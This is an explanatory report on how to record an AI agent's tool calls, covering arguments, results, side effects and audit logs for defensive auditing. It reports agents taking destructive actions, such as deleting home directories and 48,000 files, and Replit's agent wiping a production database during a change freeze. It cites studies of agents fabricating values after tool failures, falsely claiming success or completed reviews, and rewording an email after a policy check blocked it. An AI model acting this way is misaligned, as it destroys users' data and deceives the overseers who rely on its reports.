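# Recording an AI agent's tool calls: arguments, results and side effects

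## What a tool call is and what a record of it is for

A large language model on its own only writes text. If it writes "the customer should get 120 euros back", that doesn't issue a refund. To let a model act, developers connect it to tools, which are programs that do things like read a file, query a database, send an email or call a payment service. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and chooses which of these tools to use in each round. It does this by making a tool call, which is a request to run one named tool with particular values. These values, such as a file path, a query or an amount, are the call's arguments.

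An agent can make hundreds of tool calls while nobody watches, so anyone who later wants to know what it did depends on records. A record is a stored entry about one event, and a log is an ordered collection of records. Deciding what to put in each record is harder than it looks, because a tool call involves a request, an answer and often a change in another system, and these may not match.

For example, a customer complains to a shop's support desk that the goods in order 4417 arrived broken. The shop's AI agent has to refund 120 euros through a payment service and then update the customer's support ticket.

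### One turn, step by step

The program around the model is the harness. It runs the tools that the model requests, returns what they produce and stores the conversation. A turn is everything between the message that starts the work and the moment the harness hands control back. One turn can hold many rounds of model output and tool calls, as Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains for OpenAI's coding agent. For order 4417 it goes like this:

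1. The harness sends the model the complaint, the shop's instructions and a list of the available tools, with the arguments that each one accepts.
2. The model replies with a structured request. It contains the name of a tool, `create_refund`, an identifier for this call, and the arguments: the payment that belongs to order 4417 and the amount, 12000, because the payment service counts in cents.
3. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and, if they require it, asks a person to approve.
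4. The harness runs the tool, whose code sends a request over the network to the payment service.
5. The payment service creates the refund. It is the target system of this call, meaning the system on which the call acts, and the new refund is the call's side effect.
6. The tool returns a result, for instance the refund's reference number and its status. The harness labels the result with the identifier of the call, adds it to the conversation and queries the model again.

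The model now requests `update_ticket`, and the same steps follow with the ticket database as the target system. When the model has no more calls to make, it writes a closing message and the turn ends.

The model executes nothing in this sequence. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and code outside the model carries it out. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, accordingly concludes that a harness should treat the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The code that carries out the request usually belongs to the operator, but Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the operator's program normally learns of those calls only after they have finished. Who should write the record therefore depends partly on who runs the tool.

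The harness needs the identifier in the request to match each result to its call, because a model can issue several calls at once and they can finish in a different order. When that happens, a harness that pairs results with calls by position will assign one call's result to another. Joshi's rule is that every call gets exactly one result, matched by identifier, including calls that a person refused, that a stop button cut short or that never started. Joshi sorted the ways a call can end into 13 classes, and the code of the harness under study distinguished 21 outcomes within them. "Result" therefore has to cover errors, empty answers and stand-ins written by the harness, as well as the output of a tool that ran normally.

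### How arguments, result and side effect come apart

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines a tool call as a tuple (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action the agent dispatches, r is the response it receives, and S and S′ are the true states of the world before and after. The arguments are part of a, the result is r, and the side effect is whatever the call changed between S and S′. A tool is atomic if and only if r ≡ (S → S′), which means that the response faithfully encodes the change of state. According to the paper, existing agent frameworks typically assume that tools are atomic. That assumption is unsafe for tools that make payments, for example.

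Suppose the agent requests the right refund and the payment service carries it out, but the network drops the reply. The arguments and the side effect are correct, but the result is a timeout error. An agent that takes the timeout to mean the refund failed will try again. Stripe, a large payment company, allows several refunds against one charge as long as the total stays within the original amount, so if order 4417 cost 300 euros, the customer may get 240 back. The same problem can occur without a network. In Joshi's harness, a command with a three-second limit was reported as timed out but kept running and completed its side effect.

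Suppose the model writes 120 where it should have written 12000. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* specifies the amount as a whole number in the smallest unit of the currency, so this is a valid request for a refund of 1.20 euros, and the service grants it. The result is accurate and the side effect matches the arguments, so an engineer who searches the log for errors will find none. The engineer can find the mistake only by comparing the arguments with the task.

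A customer may also end up without the money even when the arguments are correct and the result is accurate when it arrives. *Refund*, a guide from Adyen, another payment company, shows an immediate response with only the status "received". A later message with `success: true` means that Adyen's own checks passed and that it forwarded the request to the card network, which can still reject the refund some days later. With Stripe, a customer's bank may send the money back, for example because the account no longer exists, and that can take up to 30 days. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five possible statuses for a refund (pending, requires action, succeeded, failed, canceled). A log entry made on the day records only the status at that time and won't reflect later changes.

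Calls that only read data can also go wrong, and they leave no side effect to check. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) queried a commercial people-search service for senior staff at companies of a certain size. With the job level written as `vp` and the size as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 records. With `vice_president` it returned zero. With the size written as "51-200" it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size given, because it had ignored the filter. Every call returned the web's standard success code and no error field. *SilentProbe* also found that agents noticed this kind of problem 12% of the time, and in 41% of cases told the user that something did not exist when it did.

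The three parts of a call also differ in how easy they are to record. The arguments and the result pass through the harness, which can log them with little effort. The side effect happens in a system that often belongs to another company, and someone has to check that system to record what changed.

### Transcript, trace and audit log

Most operators already keep some record of their agents' calls, and often several kinds whose names they use more or less interchangeably. This report separates three kinds by who reads the record and what it must establish.

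A chat transcript is the stored conversation. The user reads it, and the model receives it again with every new request so that the exchange can continue. This use can conflict with keeping evidence. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Joshi describes harnesses that blank all but the last few tool results to free up room. A harness can avoid the loss by keeping the full version in a separate file, but readers have to know which version they are reading.

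The transcript also ends with the model's own account of its work, which people tend to read first but which is weak evidence. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examined runs in which a tool call had failed and found that 6 to 26% of them ended with the agent confidently asserting a specific result it had never obtained. When a tool refused outright, the agent mostly reported the failure honestly, but partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs. So the closing line "I have refunded 120 euros on order 4417" shows only that the model wrote it, and the refund itself has to be confirmed with the payment service.

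A debugging trace helps a developer find out why a run went the way it did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines agent traces broadly, as the recorded artifacts that a run generates or consumes, including instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs, memory operations and messages between agents. The blog post *Building an internal agent* describes how one company came to need a debugging trace. At first its agents printed messages to a cloud provider's log, which many of its engineers did not know how to find. Then each run posted a message in a chat channel with its configuration, the tools it had used and a link. Finally the company bought a tracing product that displays each step of a run separately, which made debugging easy, at least for the technical staff; few others had accounts. A debugging trace can have gaps, because a developer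 chasing a recurring fault can work from a sample of runs.

An audit log is for someone who was not there and may have reason to doubt the operator. It has to be complete for the actions that matter, so that an auditor who asks about order 4417 can find the record of that order, and it has to show that nobody altered it afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades protection against alteration from 0 to 3: no protection, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, entries chained together by hashes (fixed-length fingerprints, so that a change to one entry breaks the links after it), and digitally signed entries that an outsider can verify. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises operators to put compliance-critical logs in storage that does not permit changes. Few agent systems seem to take such precautions. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident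 traces among the systems in their survey, which they describe as curated and not exhaustive.

A trace can therefore contain far more than an audit log and still be weaker evidence. Readers can't rely on product labels to tell the two apart. The data company Redpanda, for example, uses "transcript" for the complete step-by-step execution record, which is a trace in the sense above, and keeps audit logs separate.

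### The barest record and its readers

According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call carries a name, an identifier and an input, and its result carries the same identifier, some content and an error flag. Leave out the input and the content, add the time, and the refund turn shrinks to two lines:

```
10:14:07   call_01   create_refund   is_error: false
10:14:09   call_02   update_ticket   is_error: false
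```

This is about the least that could count as a record of the agent's actions, and many real logs look like it. In Nian and colleagues' terms, both actions are covered, because both calls appear, but they aren't recoverable, because nobody could reconstruct from these lines what the agent did. How much that matters depends on who is reading the log.

The operator fixing a fault wants to know what broke and whether it will break again. If the customer writes in about a refund of 1.20 euros, the two lines mislead the operator by making it look as if everything went well. If the record included the amount the model sent, the operator could solve the case in a minute.

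An investigator, often from outside, must later work out which step caused the harm and what led up to it. This is difficult even with far more detailed records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, on which the best of three early automated methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. The paper attributes this partly to logs that omit key fields. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the message, and a person approves the second version. A log that records only the successful send looks the same as the log of an agent that did nothing questionable.

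The person harmed only wants to know where their money is and who will put this right. The customer of order 4417 has no access to the harness and no use for a full trace. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that affected outsiders may need only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a route to a correction. A card refund also has a reference number, which Stripe says the customer can take to the bank to trace the payment. The shop can look up that number if its record holds the payment service's identifier for the refund. The two lines above hold only the harness's identifier, which a bank would not recognise.

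This reader currently gets the least attention. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found that 37 clearly described traces, but only one clearly described a way for someone to contest an action. One person did most of the coding of these documents, and undisclosed systems may do better, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap.

A regulator asks whether the shop followed the rules, and who is accountable if it didn't. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists four requirements for accountability: identifiable actors, a way to question them, possible consequences, and records that make actions and their justifications traceable. Suppose the shop requires a person to approve any refund above 100 euros. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on such a rule, complied, violated and undecidable. They prove that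 if a field the rule depends on is missing from every relevant entry, the verdict is undecidable however many events the log contains. The two lines include neither an amount nor an approval, so the shop could not show that it followed its rule on order 4417, even if it did.

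## Arguments: what the model asked for and what was actually run

An engineer repairing the two-line record of order 4417 would probably add the arguments first. But their values can change several times between the model's reply and the payment service, so the engineer has to decide which versions to log.

Suppose the model asks for a refund of 12000 cents. The shop sends any refund above 100 euros to a supervisor, who lowers the amount to 10000 cents and approves it. The tool's code then builds a web request and adds the shop's account. The payment service looks up the payment and finds the card used for it. A log could accurately give either 12000 or 10000 as "the amount", but a reader who saw only one of them couldn't tell whether it was the amount the model requested or the amount the supervisor approved.

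### Four versions of the same arguments

The table follows the refund and a command that deletes files through the same four stages.

| Version | What it is | Refund | Delete command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | The arguments as the model produced them | 12000 | `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` |
| Accepted | The arguments after the harness or a person has changed them | 10000 | The same text, plus a working directory and a time limit |
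| Sent | What the tool's code passes on | A web request with the amount, the payment and the shop's account | A shell process that receives the text |
| Resolved | What the names in the request turn out to refer to | One payment on one customer's card | The files that the command actually reaches |

Often all four agree. They can also differ because the model left an argument out. If it omits the refund amount, and the payment service treats a missing amount as the whole charge, a customer who paid 300 euros gets 300 back, even though no wrong number appears in the written arguments.

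### When the same text means different things

The delete command in the table is usually harmless. `rm -rf` deletes whatever paths follow it, including everything inside folders, without a confirmation prompt. `$BUILD_DIR` is a variable, a name that stands for a stored value. The shell (the program that interprets typed commands) substitutes that value before `rm` starts. If the value is `/home/ana/shop/build`, the command empties that folder, but if the value is empty, the path becomes `/*`, which covers every top-level folder on the machine, and `rm` deletes whatever it has permission to delete.

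The written, accepted and sent versions are identical in the two cases. The harness doesn't detect the difference because the shell replaces the variables with their values. To record the difference, the operator can log the value of each variable the command uses, or turn on the shell option `set -x`, which prints each command after the replacement. Both methods can copy passwords into the log, a problem covered in a later section.

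Permission checks have the same problem. Under one rule in Joshi's catalogue, a harness should approve a shell command automatically only when it can read the command exactly. Joshi's own harness failed the check for this rule, which the catalogue lists as still open.

Several deletions that users reported in 2025 and 2026 show how much a command's written text can reveal. The evidence is weak, since it consists of the users' own posts and news stories based on them.

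In one post, reprinted as *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, an agent cleaning up an old code project ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three arguments are folders inside the project. The last, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home directory, which held the desktop, documents and stored passwords. In this case the text of the command was enough to identify the cause, and Claude did so afterwards by reading the log.

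Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a case from August 2026 in which an agent ran `rm -rf` on the full path of the user's profile folder. Apparently, the agent was working in a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the folder's path begins with `/c/Users/` instead of the usual `C:\Users\`, and it mistook the unfamiliar path for a misplaced backup. Because the path had no variable in it, a record of the arguments would also be enough here to show exactly what the agent deleted, though not why.

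Later that month, an agent deleted 700 GB of data, including a week's work, while testing a script's safeguards. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked for the script to give each agent its own temporary folder and clean up afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which usually means that two pieces of code used the same variable name for different things. To understand that kind of error, the reader needs both the text of the script and the value that the variable held when the delete command ran.

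The hardest case to diagnose comes from Saw_Moe's forum post *Claude deleted my one week work!* The agent was supposed to remove one folder, named `[id]`, but removed the web application's whole directory. When it admitted the mistake, it quoted the command as `cmd /c "rd /s /q"`, which tells Windows to delete a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. The quoted command doesn't include a folder, so it has nothing to delete. The model may have written the wrong path, the path may have been mangled on its way to Windows, or the agent may have shortened the command when it reported what happened. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to compare the command the model wrote with the one sent to Windows.

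### Scripts and calls inside calls

An agent often writes a script, does something else, and then runs the script by name. The log of the third step might contain only `python cleanup.py`. The arguments are complete and accurate, but a reader can't tell from them what the script does.

If the agent created the file with a file-writing tool, the contents are in the arguments of that earlier call. But a person may have edited the file since then, or another command may have rewritten it. The record of the run should therefore include a hash of the file as it was when the script started, and the log should keep a copy of the contents with that hash. A reader can then check whether the script that ran is the one the agent wrote.

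Code-running tools accept a whole program as their argument. Suppose a faulty batch of goods reached fifty customers. The model writes a short program that fetches the fifty orders, works out each refund and calls `create_refund` in a loop. The conversation contains one call with one identifier and one result, perhaps "50 refunds created". The arguments don't include the fifty amounts, because the program computes them from data it fetches while running. The shop therefore can't apply its rule about refunds above 100 euros by checking the outer call.

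Each inner call needs its own record, with its arguments and the identifier of the outer call as its parent. The model never issued identifiers for the inner calls, so the harness has to create them, which it can do if the program's calls pass back through it. If the program contacts the payment service directly, the harness can record only the program and its printed output, and the fifty records have to come from another source.

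### The deletion of 48,000 files

A case from September 2026 combines a script that the agent wrote with names that pointed somewhere unexpected. All accounts go back to a Reddit post by the developer, which has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The most detailed account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. When it was written, nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss.

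The agent, Claude Code, was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that most of the work went well. One remaining job was to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't do this in place, so it wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy.

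The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted files in the live project. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project. The script also damaged the folder where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The deletion took 103 seconds, and the script had finished by the time the agent reported that it had broken something.

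The written arguments would have been little help, because a command that runs a cleanup script on a mirror looks like what the developer had asked for. The text of the script would have helped a reader who knew how its delete routine treats junctions, but many programmers wouldn't think to check that.

A list of the files to be deleted sounds like the obvious safeguard, yet it could easily have failed as well. With invented paths, the problem looks like this:

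```
path used by the script:   D:\mirror\data\prices.csv
path after resolving:      D:\project\data\prices.csv
```

A script that walks through a junction normally builds each path from the folder where it started. All 55,550 entries would then begin with `D:\mirror`, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong. A count made beforehand in the same way would also have been 55,550. Only the resolved paths would have shown that about 87% of the files were outside the mirror.

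A list of the 614 junctions and their destinations would have revealed this without anyone having to read tens of thousands of paths. So would an automatic check that every resolved path lies inside the folder being deleted. The check has to run before the deletion, and the links must not change in between. A record made afterwards can at most explain the loss. Here the junctions survived, so someone could still look up where they led, but a script that also removed them would have destroyed that evidence.

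### What the OpenTelemetry convention records

Many operators don't design their own records but take the format from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how programs report their activity to monitoring products. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end, which can point to a parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for the execution of a tool. These are its main fields:

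| Field | Content | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of operation, here `execute_tool` | Required |
| `error.type` | The class of error, such as `timeout` | Required if the call ended in an error |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool's name | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The call's identifier | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The parameters passed to the tool | Opt-in |
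| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool returned, if it succeeded | Opt-in |

Two further recommended fields hold the tool's description and its type. An opt-in field stays empty until the operator enables it. This is sensible for arguments and results, which may contain sensitive information, and the convention attaches a warning to both fields. But an operator who installs a compliant product and keeps the default settings gets roughly the two-line record of order 4417.

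An operator who switches on the arguments field may get either version of the arguments, because the field is defined only as "Parameters passed to the tool call". In the refund example, one compliant program could store 12000 and another 10000, depending on whether it records the values before or after the supervisor's change. Switching on the chat history field as well gives the operator a second copy, because the history includes the model's tool calls as the model wrote them. A difference between the two copies would show that the arguments were changed after the model wrote them. The span has no field for resolved values, so the operator would have to add a custom field to record a list of junctions.

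OpenTelemetry recommends that large production systems store prompts and model outputs elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put only a reference in the span. The same arrangement would suit long arguments, such as whole programs. The project plans to define a common format for the references but has not yet done so.

The convention is also unfinished. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the working group behind it dates from April 2024 and covered calls to language models before agents and tools. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that version 1.42.0 of the main specification moved the definitions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says that the old page is no longer maintained. The convention's status is "Development", meaning that it isn't stable, and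 Fngi (2026) still described it that way on 8 October in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*.

Programs built for version 1.36.0 or earlier of the convention are supposed to keep the old names by default, so old and new names are both in use. Fngi warns that a dashboard filtering on one name may silently miss part of the data after an update. Each log should therefore state which version of the convention it follows.

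### Identifiers, parallel calls and retries

The call identifier links the versions of an argument to each other and to the result. This works only if the identifier is unique, and Joshi describes several ways it may not be. Some weaker models send blank identifiers or use the same one twice in a single reply. Retries can create duplicates even with good models. If the connection drops mid-reply, the harness discards the partial reply and asks again. The new reply may reuse the same identifiers, so that one identifier has two results.

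The abandoned reply may already have had effects, because some harnesses save time by starting simple reads before the reply is complete. Joshi describes cases where the harness sent the model a message that a read had not run when it had, and where a command from a dropped reply kept running under an identifier the model never received. A log derived from the conversation will miss such a command because the conversation contains no trace of it.

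The harness should therefore give every execution an identifier of its own and store the model's identifier beside it, along with the number of the attempt. This also helps to separate events that people loosely call a retry:

- The harness repeats its request to the model, and one identifier may appear twice with different arguments.
- The model sees a timeout and asks for the same refund again. The new call has a new identifier, although the arguments are the same.
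- The tool's code resends a web request after a network error. The log shows one call, but the payment service has received two requests.

Counting identifiers therefore doesn't tell an auditor how many refunds the shop asked for.

If the harness stores the results of parallel calls in the order they finish, the sequence differs from run to run. Joshi prefers the order in which the model issued the calls, with each result written as soon as it arrives so that a crash doesn't lose finished results. This order is good for replaying a conversation but can mislead an investigator. For example, if the model issues two calls at once, one that rewrites `cleanup.py` and one that runs it, their order doesn't show whether the old or the new script ran. Start and end times usually help, and the hash of the script identifies which version ran.

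### Which versions to store

Every record of a call should include the arguments as the model wrote them. They are usually short, the harness already has them, and no other version shows what the model requested. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether a mistake was the model's or a supervisor's.

The accepted arguments need storing only when they differ from those the model asked for, along with the name of the person or rule that changed them. If nothing changed, that should be recorded too, because a missing entry could also mean that nobody checked. The request the tool sent is worth keeping when the tool's code adds or converts something important, such as an account, a recipient or a unit of currency. It can also show where a path went missing, as in Saw_Moe's case.

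Resolved values take the most work to record, and most calls don't need them. They are worth recording when a call can change or delete something and its arguments contain a name whose meaning depends on when the call runs, such as a variable, a relative path, a link, a script or a default. The record should then include what the name referred to at that time, such as the contents of a script or the destinations of the junctions in a folder.

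Recording one version of the arguments is enough when they are complete and literal, nothing altered them on the way, and the target system will always read them the same way. A refund of 12000 cents on a payment with a fixed reference number meets all three conditions if nobody changes the amount. The command `python cleanup.py` looks clear but does not meet all three. One test is to give the record to someone without access to the original machine and ask what the call acted on. If they have to guess, the record also needs the resolved values.

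## Results: what the tool returned and what the model was shown

Suppose the agent checks whether a colleague has already refunded order 4417 before doing so itself. It calls `list_refunds`, and the payment service returns the 60 refunds the shop made this week. The harness passes only the first 20 to the model, to save room in the conversation. The refund for order 4417 is number 43 on the list. The agent writes "No earlier refund exists" and pays the customer a second time.

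A log could store any of four things here under the name "result":

- The raw output is everything the tool returned, in this case all 60 refunds.
- The status is the label that marks the call as a success or an error. Here it is success.
- The shown output is the text that the harness put into the conversation, which contained 20 refunds.
- The reported output is what the model later wrote about the result, namely that no earlier refund exists.

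A reader needs both the raw output and the output shown to the model to see that the harness's limit caused the second payment. A reader with only the raw output would conclude that the model had overlooked entry 43, and one with only the shown output would blame the payment service for sending an incomplete list.

Information can also be lost before it reaches the harness. Many tools are wrappers, short programs that call a service and reshape its reply. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, therefore compares the service's output with the wrapper's output and then with the agent's response. If a wrapper drops fields or pages, the operator also needs the service's original reply.

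The status is useful only if the reader knows what it refers to. A shell command ends with an exit code, which is zero for success. The tool that runs the command can work while the command fails, and a harness that checks only the tool will record a success. The record also needs a place for error text from failed calls, since OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines the result field only for calls that succeeded.

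### How a call can end

Some results in a log are placeholders that the harness wrote for calls that never ran. The table lists the 13 classes of ending from Joshi. Its last column is inferred from the causes Joshi gives.

| Ending | Cause | Did the tool run? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | The tool ran normally | Yes |
| Failed | The tool ran and reported an error | Yes |
| Malformed call | Unreadable arguments or an unknown tool | No |
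| Refused by a limit | The run had used up its calls, time or money | No |
| Refused by an extension | An added program vetoed the call | No |
| Refused by mode | The current mode doesn't allow the action | No |
| Refused by a guard | A built-in check, for example against repeated calls | No |
| Refused by permission | A rule, a safety check or a person said no | No |
| Request closed unanswered | The run stopped while waiting for approval | No |
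| Interrupted | Someone stopped the call before or during its work | Perhaps |
| Discarded | The harness threw away the model's reply and asked again | Perhaps |
| Not run, reply lost | The model's reply broke off before the call started | No |
| Unknown after a crash | The program died before it wrote the result | Unknown |

Many logs record only success or error, so they don't distinguish a refund that the bank's system rejected from one that a supervisor turned down. Adding a "refused" category would still be too coarse. Joshi describes a harness in which pressing Stop closed an open approval request, and the model then received a message that someone had denied it. An investigator reading that message would look for a supervisor who had said no, even though nobody had answered the request.

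The list has no class for a timeout. When a time limit ends the harness's wait, the harness may kill the command or let it continue in the background. A command may also continue after a user stops it. Joshi tested this three times by pressing Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Each time, the harness immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end and completed its side effect.

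The log should still keep that result, because it is what the model received and acted on. When the command actually ends, the harness can add a separate entry with the same call identifier and the exit code. After a crash, the harness may no longer be running to add this entry, so the operator has to check the target system, which a later section covers.

The screen does not reliably show how these calls ended. In Joshi's scheme, a discarded call disappears from the display, which is convenient for the user, but the log must still include it.

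### Shortened and empty results

Tools can return far more text than a model can take in. The harness can cut the text off at a fixed length, which loses the rest unless the harness saves it somewhere. It can also save the full text to a file and give the model a short preview with the file's location. Joshi requires the full output to stay retrievable in either case.

To save space, the operator can store each long output once. The recorder computes a hash of the full text, saves the text under that hash, and puts only the hash and the length in the record. If the agent reads the same file ten times, all ten records point to one copy. The shown output then needs no copy of its own, only a note of which part the model received:

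```
call_07   list_refunds
status    success (set by the payment service)
raw       hash 9f2c...   48,000 characters
shown     characters 1 to 16,000, then "40 more refunds not shown"
```

Saving the output to a file does not guarantee that the model reads the right part of it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested this on 158 multiple-choice questions with agents that operate PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and writes reports of up to 846,800 characters. When the agents read the reports through an outline, they computed the correct value about as often as when the harness pasted in a shortened report, but they gave it as their answer less often. In one run the acidity appeared as 2.751 in the simulator's report and as 2.75065 in a file that the agent had set up itself, and the answer depended on which of the two it read. A log of such a run has to include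 every partial read with its range, because otherwise a reader can tell only that the correct value was somewhere in the file, not whether the model saw it.

The harness can shorten results again later in the run, when it clears old ones or condenses the conversation to make room. Joshi mentions that it can keep one line for each cleared result, such as "ran X, exit 0, 40 lines". Once the harness has condensed the conversation, the model works from a paraphrase, and any mistake in the paraphrase looks like something the tool returned.

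An empty output is hard to interpret. Many commands that create or move files print nothing when they succeed, but a search that finds nothing may also print nothing, and so may a program whose output got lost. Joshi's harness replaces an empty result with the text "(completed with no output)" so that the model doesn't mistake it for a failure. The log should show that the tool returned zero characters and that the harness added the text. With this and the exit code, a reader can usually tell which case it was.

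### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move his files into a new folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. According to Gupta's own analysis, summarised in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the folder (`mkdir`) failed, but the agent didn't notice. It then moved the files without checking whether the folder existed. Because there was no folder, Windows gave each file the same new name, so each one overwrote the one before.

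It isn't clear that there was an error message in this case, although it has become a standard example of an agent ignoring an error. The agent wrote that `mkdir` "likely failed silently", as quoted in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. "Likely" suggests that the agent was guessing from the missing folder. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had produced the technical analysis with the help of AI.

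Several people in the discussion doubted the analysis. One had read it and still asked what the error was, suspecting that the agent's sandbox had blocked a folder outside the project. Another objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name. A third said that Windows creates the missing folder in that case. The last two claims can't both be right, and no one settled the question.

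The exit code and raw output of `mkdir`, and the text shown to the model, would have narrowed down what went wrong. If that text included an error, the model had ignored it; if the error was only in the raw output, the harness had dropped it. One participant in the discussion had seen agents that didn't detect that a terminal command had failed, and others that received too little of its output to be useful. If the exit code was zero, the folder may well have existed, and the first step was to look for it elsewhere on the disk.

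### Replit's agent and the rollback

In the other well-known case of that month, an agent from the online coding service Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that when he questioned the agent, it admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries". Analytics India Magazine adds that the agent had seen an empty database and assumed that its next command would be safe.

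The agent made both statements after the fact. The panic is impossible to check, but a record of each query, the database it went to, its status and the number of rows returned would show whether the queries came back empty because the database was already empty or because the agent was querying the wrong one.

According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent then also claimed that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin reports in the same posts that the rollback worked. The posts contain no output from an attempted rollback, so there is no sign that the agent based its claim on a tool result. The claim also conflicted with a description of the feature, quoted by The Stack, in which a rollback covers "any database changes".

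Journalists nevertheless repeated the claim as fact. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback features. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's logs confirmed the deletion was irreversible, although these "logs" seem to have been chat messages in Lemkin's screenshots. Lemkin recovered the data, but a customer who believed the agent might not have tried to.

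### How often agents misstate results

Two incidents, both known mainly through the users' own posts, can't show how common this is. Several experiments from 2026 give a better idea. In the most detailed one, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model to call a tool and made sure that the tool returned nothing usable. The questions asked for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, so the model could not know the answer from elsewhere. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value without warning or declined for an invented reason, such as a policy that did not exist. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did this in 14.1% of 688 cases, with large differences between types of failure:

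| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An explicit error (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |
| "OK", but the output broke off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but the needed field was missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", but the value was outdated or unavailable | 18.6% |
| "OK", but the value was garbled | 23.3% |
| "OK", but `[REDACTED]` stood in place of the value | 45.3% |

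The figures for garbled and redacted values include responses that repeated the unusable text as if it were the answer, which would mislead few people. A larger Gemini model assigned the labels, and humans annotated a sample of only 30. Still, the difference between the figures for an explicit error and a false "OK" is too large for labelling mistakes to explain.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found the same pattern across six models and 1,920 trials. The agents recognised that something had gone wrong in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a wrong value in the right format. The lower figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none. Asking the agents to check after every call did not close the gap between the two kinds of failure.

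But an explicit error isn't always enough. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with a plainly visible failure, and people scored all 3,600 responses. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened. The table shows 0.0%, but the false claims in this study were concentrated in tasks where the user insisted on a choice between answers or wanted the failure concealed. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85% for forced choices and close to zero for neutral requests. The tasks also differed between these groups, so the wording may not be the only cause. An operator whose users press for a definite answer should probably expect more false claims than the neutral rate suggests.

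### The agent's summary as evidence

A final summary covers many calls, so it can also mislead by leaving things out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents given files to review left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. A list of the files the agent opened is enough to reveal the omission.

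Wrong summaries can also spread into other systems. In one run described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told the user that a flight booking was complete without verifying that it had gone through. It also entered both flights in the user's calendar as confirmed, so checking the summary against the calendar would not have revealed that the booking was unverified.

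A common safeguard is to have a second model read the log and judge whether the agent succeeded. However, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that such judges tend to reward the behaviour that accompanies false claims of success. The study compared agents' claims with the state of the databases behind a set of simulated personal apps. Agents designed to announce when they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

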